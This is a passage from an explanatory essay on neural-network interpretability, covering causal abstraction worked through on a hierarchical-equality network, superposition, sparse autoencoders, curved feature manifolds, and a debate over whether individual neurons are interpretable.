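where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) its complexity. They count E as hard to vary if no small edit raises the score.

Suppose an account of a network has a log accuracy of −10 and a complexity of 20, so its score, log accuracy minus complexity, is −30. A researcher notices some wrong predictions and adds an exception to cover them. If the exception raises the log accuracy to −7 and adds 5 to the complexity, the new score is −7 − 25 = −32, and the account was better without it. If the exception instead raises the log accuracy to −2, the score becomes −27, so the original account was missing something. The definition only compares an account with similar accounts, so a completely different algorithm could still score higher.

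Simplicity matters especially for causal abstraction. A network is itself a causal model, so it would count as a perfect account of itself if simplicity were not required. Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit causal abstraction explanations with being testable, but complain that researchers mostly explain one circuit at a time and pay little attention to how circuits relate to each other.

They are more enthusiastic about compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee that the network's accuracy is at least some value. Running the network on every input always gives such a guarantee, but it takes an enormous amount of computation. A good explanation provides shortcuts that make the proof shorter while keeping the guarantee close to the network's real accuracy, so the method measures the explanation's simplicity and accuracy together. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees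 for much larger models.

### Five demands on an account

We can reasonably demand the following of someone who claims to understand how a network performs a task, though not everyone mentioned above would agree to every demand.

- The account should be causal, so that changing a part of the network has the effect it predicts. Philosophers who explain events by general laws or by statistical correlation reject this, and so do researchers who are content with probes. Lillicrap and Kording would rather look for causes in the training process than in the trained weights.
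- It should be right on new inputs. Woodward would settle for a limited range of them. Sharkey and colleagues ask for prediction on arbitrary inputs, but their definition lets a researcher off if the knowledge serves another practical goal.
- It should be simpler than the network. A mechanist who thinks that more detail always makes a better explanation can refuse this one. Lillicrap and Kording accept it and suspect that, for a network trained on a complex task, nobody will be able to meet it.
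- It should be better than its rivals. This matters because, as critics of such accounts argue, a researcher with enough freedom in choosing the parts can fit almost any algorithm to a network. On an ability-based definition, two accounts that work equally well for the purpose at hand don't need a winner.
- It should be explicit about what it leaves out, including which inputs it covers and how closely it matches the network on them. If one takes Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ban on gaps literally, admitting to a gap disqualifies the account altogether. Elsewhere they are more relaxed, and quote with approval Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision.

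## Stating the task's causal structure and what it takes to implement it

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers first have to write the algorithm in a form that allows interventions. One example is hierarchical equality, a task small enough to check every step by hand. The input is two pairs of objects. The objects within each pair are either the same or different, and the correct output is yes if this relation is the same for both pairs. Two squares beside two stars get a yes, and so do a square and a circle beside a star and a triangle. Two squares beside a star and a triangle get a no, because only the first pair matches.

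Psychologists use the task to test abstract thought because it requires judging a relation between relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while other primates and pigeons have not. Two-year-olds can do it if someone first gives them symbols. Some researchers argued that the task needs a system built to manipulate symbols, and that neural networks would not generalise correctly. Networks have since learned the task, which leaves the question of whether they learned the same steps.

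### The algorithm as a causal model

The obvious method is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. To write this as a causal model, one lists the variables and gives each a rule that fixes its value from the variables it depends on. To keep the numbers small, let every object be either 0 or 1. The inputs are A1, A2, A3 and A4, and the rules are:

- B1 is 1 if A1 = A2, and 0 otherwise.
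- B2 is 1 if A3 = A4, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 ("yes") if B1 = B2, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. If we force B1 to 0 on the same input, B1 no longer depends on A1 and A2, C compares 0 with 0, and the answer becomes yes.

As with the two ways of adding three numbers, different steps can give the same answers here. A second algorithm could compare A1 with A3, compare A2 with A4, and then compare the results. With inputs of 0 and 1, both algorithms answer yes exactly when an even number of inputs are 1, so they agree on all sixteen input combinations. But the second algorithm has no variable that stores whether A1 equals A2, so an intervention on B1 has no counterpart in it.

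### Exact transformation

A network is also a causal model, with neurons as its variables and rules that come from the weights. So we need to know how a simple causal model must relate to a detailed one to describe it correctly. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) proposed a basic relation called exact transformation.

It uses two maps. The map τ takes a complete state of the network and returns a complete state of the algorithm. The map ω takes an intervention on the network and returns an intervention on the algorithm. Write L for the network, H for the algorithm, and Run for the state that a model ends up in. Then H is an exact transformation of L if

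τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, a researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, she translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe these as two routes that have to end at the same place. (The original definition allows for random noise and compares probability distributions. Nothing is random in the examples here.)

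Every permitted intervention on the algorithm must also have at least one counterpart in the network. And if one intervention on the network extends another, its translation must extend the other's translation. Otherwise, a researcher might be able to add a second intervention to the first in the network even though the matching interventions on the algorithm contradict each other.

Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical example of a failed match. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some experiments found that raising it made heart disease more likely and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects, so a model that contains only the total cannot correctly predict both. A direction in activation space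 could have the same problem if it adds up two quantities that the network uses differently.

How much an exact transformation shows depends on which interventions it covers. Suppose a researcher sets only the inputs, and chooses a τ that ignores the hidden neurons and computes B1 and B2 directly from the inputs. The equation then holds for any network that gives the right answers, and even for a lookup table, because τ performs all the algorithm's steps.

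Beckers and Halpern think the definition is far too broad, partly because a separately chosen ω can hide real differences between the interventions on the two models, and a convenient choice of probabilities can also hide differences. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example in which the simple model loses a causal link between two variables and still counts as an exact transformation of the same detailed model.

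### Constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern therefore give a series of increasingly strict definitions. In the stricter ones, τ determines ω, so nobody can choose ω to suit the result. The strictest, which they expect to be the most useful in practice, is constructive abstraction. It gives each variable of the algorithm its own non-overlapping group of lower-level variables (neurons, in a network) and a map from the group's values to the variable's values. Together these maps make up τ. Setting a whole group to certain values then corresponds to setting its variable to the value the map gives for them.

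For example, a detailed model of an election might follow 99 individual voters, while a simpler one records only the vote totals of three groups of 33. Forcing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to forcing that group's total in the simpler model. Forcing only voter 3 to vote yes has no counterpart there, because the group's total still depends on how the other 32 people vote.

This definition rules out the trick with τ. Someone who claims that a network computes B1 must point to neurons that hold it, and setting those neurons must change the answer in the same way as setting B1 would. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) brought the definition to neural networks. Beckers and Halpern also conjectured that a slightly weaker definition, strong abstraction, implies separate groups under a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples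 of strong abstractions that are not constructive.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network whose weights make the algorithm a constructive abstraction of it. Its first hidden layer is

H1 = ReLU(A1 − A2), H2 = ReLU(A2 − A1),
H3 = ReLU(A3 − A4), H4 = ReLU(A4 − A3),

where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. If the first pair matches, H1 and H2 are both 0, and if it doesn't, one of them is 1. The sum d1 = H1 + H2 is therefore 0 for "same" and 1 for "different", and d2 = H3 + H4 does the same job for the second pair.

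The second hidden layer computes ReLU(d1 − d2), ReLU(d2 − d1), d1 and d2. The first two of these add up to |d1 − d2|. The output neuron takes that sum, subtracts 0.99 times d1 and 0.99 times d2, and applies ReLU again:

Y = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99(d1 + d2)).

An output of zero means yes, and anything above zero means no.

| Input | d1 | d2 | Before the last ReLU | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
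| Both pairs match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Only the first pair matches | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Only the second pair matches | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Neither pair matches | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Yes |

The subtraction matters when the objects can be numbers other than 0 and 1. If they are all 0 or 1, |d1 − d2| alone gives the right answers. But if one pair differs by 2 and the other by 5, |d1 − d2| is 3, which would wrongly mean no. Subtracting 0.99 × 7 = 6.93 brings the result below zero. With a weight of exactly 1, the network would always answer yes, because |d1 − d2| is never larger than d1 + d2.

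The paper gives the two 0.99 weights as positive, which must be a slip. With positive weights, two pairs that both differ would give an output of 1.98, meaning no. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) includes the minus signs in its formula for a larger version of the network.

We match the algorithm to the network by assigning B1 to the group {H1, H2} and B2 to the group {H3, H4}. Each group's map gives 1 if its two neurons have equal values and 0 otherwise. We match each input variable to its own input neuron and C to Y, where Y = 0 counts as C = 1. No group includes neurons from the second hidden layer.

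With (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base, the first hidden layer is (0, 0, 1, 0), the output is 0.01, and the answer is no. With (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0). Running the base with H1 and H2 from the source changes that layer to (1, 0, 1, 0), so d1 and d2 are both 1, the output is 0, and the answer switches to yes. The algorithm predicts this because the source's value for B1 and the base's value for B2 are both 0, and so equal.

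A single success like this is weak evidence. If H1 and H2 instead stored whether A1 equals A3, as in the rival algorithm, this source would also predict a yes, because its A1 and A3 differ. The source (1, 0, 1, 0) separates the two algorithms because A1 differs from A2 but equals A3. The original algorithm still predicts yes, while the rival predicts no. This source again gives H1 = 1 and H2 = 0, so the network answers yes, and the rival's claim about these two neurons is wrong.

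Any swap of these groups leaves d1 and d2 each at 0 or 1, so the four rows of the table cover every combination of base and source. The larger version has three shapes and 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 pairs of base and source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources (one for each group). Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked these with code.

The match can fail if a researcher forces H1 and H2 both to 5. They are equal, so the map gives "same", but d1 is now 10. If the second pair matches, the output is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, meaning no, while the algorithm's answer is yes. No input makes both neurons positive at once, so Geiger, Harding and Icard can leave the map undefined for such values and count only those that arise on actual inputs. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) call this weaker relation interchange abstraction and remark that researchers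 have not agreed on which definition suits which situation.

The network has thirteen variables and the algorithm has seven. *Causal Abstraction* proves that any matching of this kind can be broken down into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. Here, dropping the second hidden layer leaves nine variables, and merging H1 with H2 and H3 with H4 leaves seven. The last step merges the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "different", because the answer doesn't depend on which object in a pair is larger.

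### A variable spread over two neurons

Training often doesn't give each variable its own neurons. To see what happens then, suppose that the network stores H1 and H3 only as the mixtures

G1 = (H1 + H3)/√2 and G3 = (H1 − H3)/√2,

and keeps H2 and H4 as they are. G3 can be negative, so these values would have to sit in a layer without a ReLU, such as a transformer's residual stream. The next layer's weights change to match. Wherever that layer used H1 it now uses (G1 + G3)/√2, and wherever it used H3 it uses (G1 − G3)/√2. Every input gives the same output as before.

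With the same base and source, the activations are as follows.

| Run | G1 | H2 | G3 | H4 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | No |
| Source | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | No |
| Base with G3 from the source | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | No |
| Base with the H1 direction and H2 from the source | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The base and the source differ only in G3, and the answer for both is no. A swap that leaves out G3 changes nothing, and a swap that includes it makes the whole layer identical to the source's. So none of the fifteen possible swaps of whole neurons in this layer produces a yes.

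The quantity H1 is still there, as the coordinate on the direction that has weight 1/√2 on G1 and 1/√2 on G3. That coordinate is 0 for the base and 1 for the source. Replacing it moves the base's activation by 1 along the direction:

(0.71, −0.71) + (0.71, 0.71) = (1.41, 0), after rounding.

H2 is 0 in both runs, so swapping it along with the direction changes nothing. Converting back gives H1 = 1 and H3 = 1, so both pairs count as different and the answer is yes. The ordinary input (1, 0, 1, 0) produces exactly the same activations. A researcher who swapped only whole neurons would have missed the algorithm, even though the network computes the same quantities as before.

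Forcing G1 and G3 to constants would have erased both H1 and H3. The swap along the direction keeps the H3 that the base input produced, so each neuron's new value depends partly on its old one. Earlier theory mostly dealt with interventions that completely override a variable's rule. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended it to interventions that modify the existing rule, provided that they still behave like ordinary interventions. Two interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on the same variable must cancel an earlier one.

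Geiger, Harding and Icard call an invertible re-description of a model's variables a translation. An algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of that network, and they propose this as the definition of implementing an algorithm. For the network with G1 and G3, the translation is a rotation combined with a reflection. It recovers H1 and H3, and the groups are then the same as before. They also describe a network trained on hierarchical equality in which researchers found no matching groups of neurons. Learning a rotation from data and applying it to a hidden layer was enough to reveal the algorithm.

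Other invertible re-descriptions are much stranger. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit in which D1 records whether A1 equals A2, D2 computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and C copies D2. No other variable depends on D1, so changing it alone never affects the answer. But suppose we define B1 as D1 and let B2 be 1 when D1 equals D2. We can recover D1 and D2 from B1 and B2, so the re-description is invertible, and in the new variables the circuit is exactly the original algorithm.

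But forcing B1 to 0 now requires setting D1 to 0 and also giving D2 a new rule, which returns 1 when A3 and A4 differ. This hardly seems like finding a step that the circuit already had, since the intervention itself adds the separate comparison of A3 and A4. How strict the definition is depends on the class of translations it permits, which could be anything from rotations to all invertible maps.

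### When a part represents something

Geiger, Harding and Icard use three tests from Harding to judge claims such as that H3 and H4 represent whether the second pair matches. The tests are information, use and possible misrepresentation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rely on them.

H3 and H4 meet all three conditions. Both are zero exactly when A3 equals A4, so they carry the information, and a probe could establish that much. Swapping them changes the answer as the algorithm predicts, so the network uses the information. They can also misrepresent. If we run the input (1, 1, 1, 1), on which both pairs match, and force H3 to 1, the network answers no, as it would if the second pair differed. When the network stores G1 and G3 instead, the H1 direction and H2 together represent the first pair. In the strange circuit, no set of activations represents the second pair on its own, and we can only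 point to the operations that change B2.

Misrepresentation is harder to establish when nobody intervenes. Suppose the objects can be 0, 0.95 or 1, and an engineer changes the first hidden layer to ignore differences smaller than 0.1. For example, H1 becomes ReLU(A1 − A2 − 0.1). On the input (1, 0.95, 1, 0), both pairs differ, so the right answer is yes. But H1 and H2 are both 0, as they would be for a matching pair, while H3 is 0.9. The output is 0.009, so the network's answer is no.

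The natural explanation, that H1 and H2 misrepresent 1 and 0.95 as the same, assumes that the network implements the original algorithm, which it does only approximately. An algorithm that tests whether the objects in each pair are within 0.1 of each other matches the network exactly. Under this algorithm, H1 and H2 correctly represent "close enough", and no part of the network misrepresents anything. One can write other mistakes into the algorithm in the same way. To say that a network misrepresents something on an ordinary input, one therefore has to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly worse.

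Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons to describe a network with a simpler algorithm, even if it matches the network less accurately. If a larger system treats the network's wrong answers as errors and tends to correct them, the simpler algorithm describes what the network is moving towards. Simpler algorithms may also predict better on new inputs. Rubenstein and colleagues also allow that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an accurate but complex one.

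The argument from prediction works when the mistakes are rare and irregular, because adding a long list of exceptions to an algorithm doesn't help predict the network's answer to the next input. The argument doesn't work for the altered network, because "within 0.1" is hardly more complicated than "equal" and predicts the network's answer better. Whenever exactly one of the two pairs consists of 1 and 0.95, "within 0.1" predicts the answer correctly and "equal" doesn't. Calling this case a misrepresentation would require something like the other reason, for instance evidence that further training would make the network tell 1 and 0.95 apart.

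## Choosing the parts: neurons, directions, curved surfaces or weights

Someone chose the weights of the small hierarchical equality network so that H1 and H2 would hold the first comparison. Nobody chooses the weights of a trained network this way, so before testing whether it follows an algorithm, a researcher has to decide what kind of part to look for: single neurons, directions, curves inside a subspace, or pieces of the weights. Each option assumes something about how networks store and process information, and a wrong assumption can hide an algorithm that the network does follow, as swapping whole neurons did for G1 and G3.

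Mueller and colleagues complain that researchers often don't state which kind of unit they chose. They compare the kinds largely by how hard each is to search and how much it can express. Researchers can test every layer of a model one at a time, but a layer holds everything the model is computing at that depth, so a successful swap reveals little. Neurons are finer and still easy to list. Directions can capture quantities that no single neuron holds, but they are much harder to search for. Mueller and colleagues don't name a best unit, though they think researchers rely too heavily on linear units and should look for more expressive ones that people can still understand.

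### Several hypotheses called "linear"

People mean different things by the linear representation hypothesis. The weakest version, which hardly anyone disputes, is that linear probes can recover many quantities from activations. A causal version adds that changing the coordinate along a direction changes the output as if the quantity itself had changed. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses a version that also covers amounts, in which a concept is a direction and its intensity is how far the activation reaches along it. A looser version allows a subspace of several dimensions and leaves open how the values are arranged inside it. Causal abstraction with rotations needs only this looser version.

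The strongest version of this view is that networks compute only with quantities stored along directions. Researchers call these quantities features, a word with no agreed definition. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, explains that if each feature also had a single meaning, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. The essay adds that every feature could have a direction even if many features meant nothing to a person. Someone can therefore accept that a model stores the country in a question along a direction and still doubt that a catalogue of features would fully describe the model.

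Layers can easily use directions, because the weighted sum inside a neuron can read the coordinate along any direction in one step. Attention heads read the residual stream in the same way, and its individual entries are no more special than other directions. Interventions, such as the one by Giulianelli and colleagues on grammatical number, also support the view that networks use some directions, but this evidence is far from a complete catalogue of them.

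### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with a thousand neurons has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to represent more than a thousand features. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network gets around this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, since a high-dimensional space has vastly more of those. Two random directions of length 1 in a thousand dimensions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of around 0.03, so a feature stored along one barely changes the value read along the other.

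In two dimensions the crowding is much worse, which makes it easier to see. Put three features at 120 degrees to each other:

u1 = (1, 0), u2 = (−0.5, 0.87), u3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each feature is either absent or present with strength 1, and the activation is the sum of the directions of those present.

| Features present | Activation | Reading on u1 | Reading on u2 | Reading on u3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
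| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unwanted part of each reading is called interference. When only one feature is present, the next layer can remove the interference with a ReLU, which turns both readings of −0.5 into zero. When two features are present, each appears at half strength, and when all three are present, the activation is the same as if there were none. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together.

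Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how Anthropic trained a tiny network to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. When all the features mattered at once, the network gave one neuron each to 30 of them and failed on the rest. Superposition appeared as the features became rarer. The post also gives an example of five concepts stored in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together can look like "apple".

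Interference also causes problems for interventions. Suppose the base has only feature 2, so its activation is (−0.5, 0.87), and the source has only feature 1. A researcher who wants to add feature 1 sets the base's coordinate on u1 to the source's value of 1. The activation becomes (1, 0.87), and the reading on u2 drops from 1 to 0.25, so she has mostly erased a feature she meant to keep. Causal abstraction requires separate parts for separate variables, but a plane can hold only two mutually perpendicular directions, so no rotation can give each of the three features its own part. In a large layer, each overlap is smaller, but there are many more of them.

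Researchers came to suspect superposition largely because of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas. If a layer of two neurons stores one feature along (0.6, 0.8) and another along (−0.8, 0.6), both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular. A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. A reader of that post gives the example of a neuron that tracks entropy. Its activation rises when a gas gets warmer and also when two gases mix, which would seem unrelated to someone who had never heard of entropy.

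### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If features do overlap like this, someone has to find their directions, and preferably without guessing the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do so. It turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, called latents, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

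E is a matrix of weights, b and c are constant vectors, and each d is a learned direction of length 1. Training adjusts all of these to make the following small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes most latents to zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, mostly used a version that keeps the 32 largest latents and has 64 times as many latents in total as the residual stream has entries.

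The loss is computed from the activations alone, not from how the network uses them. In the three-feature example with λ = 0.1, an autoencoder that has learned u1, u2 and u3 needs two latents at strength 1 to rebuild (0.5, 0.87) exactly, so the penalty is 0.2. But (0.5, 0.87) has length 1, so a single latent for that direction would reduce the penalty to 0.1. If features 1 and 2 often appear together, an autoencoder with a spare latent can learn their combination as another direction. Its list of features then includes one that the network may never treat as a unit.

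A latent is like a probe trained without labels, and researchers need an intervention to show whether the network uses what the latent tracks. To change a latent from z to z′, they add (z′ − z)d to the original activation.

People often judge latents by how well a language model can describe them. The model gets texts that activated a latent and writes a description. In a test called fuzzing, a model then gets the description and texts with some tokens marked, and predicts whether the marked tokens activated the latent.

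Heap and colleagues ran this test on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In the largest model, the results for the trained network and the random copies overlapped, even though a random network has learned nothing and should ideally score very poorly. Only a control that gave every token fresh random noise as its embedding stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

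One plausible explanation is that a random network still passes on the structure of the text. The word "cat" enters as the same vector each time, so a latent that responds to "cat" is easy to find and describe. Consistent with this, latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. So the autoencoders did pick up a difference between the networks, but the usual score doesn't reflect it. This weakens any claim that rests on good descriptions, but is much less of a problem for one that rests on interventions.

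### Days of the week on a circle

Some quantities don't seem to lie on a line. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* (2026) asked Meta's open model Llama-3.1 8B questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday. The activations for the seven days formed seven clusters in a rough circle. So did the output probabilities, because a model that answers Monday gives Sunday and Tuesday higher probabilities than Thursday. Goodfire credits Engels and colleagues, among others, with finding circles for days and months in 2024.

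If the days of the week lie on an idealised circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Thursday is three sevenths of the way round, at (−0.90, 0.43). Steering a model from Monday to Thursday usually means adding a vector, which moves the activation in a straight line. Halfway along, the activation is at (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre, where there is no day. When Goodfire steered a model in a straight line like this, the model's likely next words weren't days of the week. When Goodfire moved the activation around the circle instead, probability shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on.

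Goodfire got a similar result with a model that predicts images of a car in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car formed a curve. Moving along the curve moved the car smoothly up and down the hill. Moving in a straight line instead garbled the images, or made the car jump to another place because the line crossed a different part of the curve.

Sparse autoencoders handle such curves poorly. Goodfire found a curve of words that roughly rhyme with "-ore", running from "door" to "wire", and listed 23 autoencoder features that covered it. The features' labels included words beginning with "Hor", the word "Horde" in gaming, and legal terms such as "Petitioner", so it would be hard to guess from the list that the curve was about rhyme. Goodfire says it is possible to rebuild a curve from autoencoder features, but leaves the method to a later post.

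Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in August 2025 that they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained language model stores non-linearly. The weekday circle is consistent with this, because a circle lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear subspace. A researcher can move the activation directly from Monday to Thursday by replacing both of its coordinates in that plane, without knowing that there is a circle. Curvature alone can't produce a counterexample, because every curve fits inside some subspace.

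A real counterexample would need two variables that share a subspace and that no rotation can separate. Suppose a network stores two values a and b, each 1 or −1, in the single number 10a + b. The number 9 means a = 1 and b = −1, and changing only b gives 11. Both values can be recovered, but they share a single direction, so swapping the coordinate along it replaces both at once.

Csordás and colleagues found something of this kind in 2024 in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a vector as they go. They trained the networks to repeat a sequence, and the smallest ones kept the items apart by giving them different magnitudes instead of different directions. These networks were built for one task, though, and were not pretrained language models.

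The later results from language models don't have this form, because each describes one quantity on one curve. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a language model keeps the number of characters in the current line of text on a smooth curve. Goodfire's cases from 2026 include months, letters and ages. The statement of August 2025 therefore still seems true.

Knowing the curve is still useful because it shows which values real inputs can produce. No input produces a point near the middle of the weekday circle, just as none made H1 and H2 both 5 in the hierarchical equality network. An interchange intervention avoids such values in the part it swaps, since the new value comes from a real input. Knowing the curve matters more for steering, where the new value may not come from a real input. The drawback is that allowing curves gives researchers more freedom in fitting. There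 is a proof that almost any algorithm can be made to match a network if researchers may use any invertible map, however complicated.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field should never have given up on neurons. He had helped build the case against them, first in the image research with Olah and then in a project at OpenAI. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he returns to the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and says he now thinks it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way.

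His alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to detect one thing early in training and later extends to related things. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He blames poor architecture for much of the remaining difficulty in interpreting neurons. In InceptionV1, an early image model, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. He retrained it with an improved architecture, keeping the size and data the same, and judged 99 to 100% of those neurons easy to interpret.

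For language models, Cammarata counts the positive and negative signs of a neuron's activation as separate poles. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The Hindustan Times reported that he also examined a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. The figure from his 2023 OpenAI project was 1.7%.

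The 1.7% and the newer figures of 70% and 90% use different criteria, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. The 2023 project had a language model write an explanation of a neuron, simulated the neuron's activations from the explanation, and compared them with the real ones. The 1.7% is the share of neurons that did well on the most generous version of that score. The newer figures are the shares of neurons for which researchers with better AI tools found one main meaning. It is much easier to see that a neuron is about the *Titanic* than to predict its activation on every word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also warns that the figures aren't directly comparable. For GPT-2 XL, the network stayed the same, so the change must come from some mixture of better tools and a more lenient criterion, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

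Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers are rough, because they depend on which weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him, and whether all of that counts as one thing is a matter of taste.

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, finds this definition of a single meaning too loose and thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic. If "iy" and "do it yourself" can count as one job, it is hard to say what couldn't. Such a description is easy to vary, in the sense used earlier, because a surprising activation can be called another offshoot. Cammarata's better examples avoid this problem. One neuron in a frontier model responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. He decoded the addresses,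 a check that could have failed, and found that they contained "pr" words too.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaces some of the judgement with tests on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts.

- They set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each run. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%.
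- They traced what drives each neuron and what its output affects, and grouped the results into "modes", or kinds of computation. Most neurons had one mode or one that mattered far more than the others.
- From a written description, a judge model could tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy against random text. Random text is an easy comparison, because a vague description of a neuron for Colorado would pass.
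- They removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description. In the range of strong activations, this recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo.

The last test is the most convincing because the description has to perform the neuron's function inside the model. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post by inneratom-ai (2026), challenges the first result. It points out that the figure comes from a single model and that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched. The post allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed, which is the relevant measure for a person who wants to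 follow a computation, rose about twentyfold.

Other evidence favors neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, which removes one reason for training an autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its output is the same even though its inputs look unrelated. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

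All this concerns neurons inside MLP layers and gives no reason to favour single entries of the residual stream. A neuron can also have one meaning without being a variable of an algorithm. H1 and H2 are each easy to describe, but the first comparison needs both, so a search over single neurons would find neither sufficient. Shone and Dunlap report that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. In a more alarming version of the worry, which the Hindustan Times attributes to Nanda, the neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan for world domination whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks.

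### Taking the weights apart

Neurons, directions and curves are all ways to divide up activations, which depend on the input as well as the network. Structure found in activations may therefore come from the input, as much of what the autoencoders found in the random Pythia models must have come from the text. Goodfire compares activations to a model's thoughts and notes that reading them doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them. The weights are the same for every input, so a group of researchers has tried to divide up the weights instead.

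For a tiny example, take a layer that computes two outputs from x1 and x2:

0.6x1 + 0.8x2 and −0.8x1 + 0.6x2.

We can split the layer's weights into two pieces. The first reads the direction (0.6, 0.8) and writes to the first output, and the second reads (−0.8, 0.6) and writes to the second output. Each piece is called rank-one because it reads one direction and writes along one direction. On the input (3, 4), the first piece gives 5 and the second gives 0, so deleting the second wouldn't change the output. On (3, 1), the pieces give 2.6 and −1.8, so deleting either would change the output.

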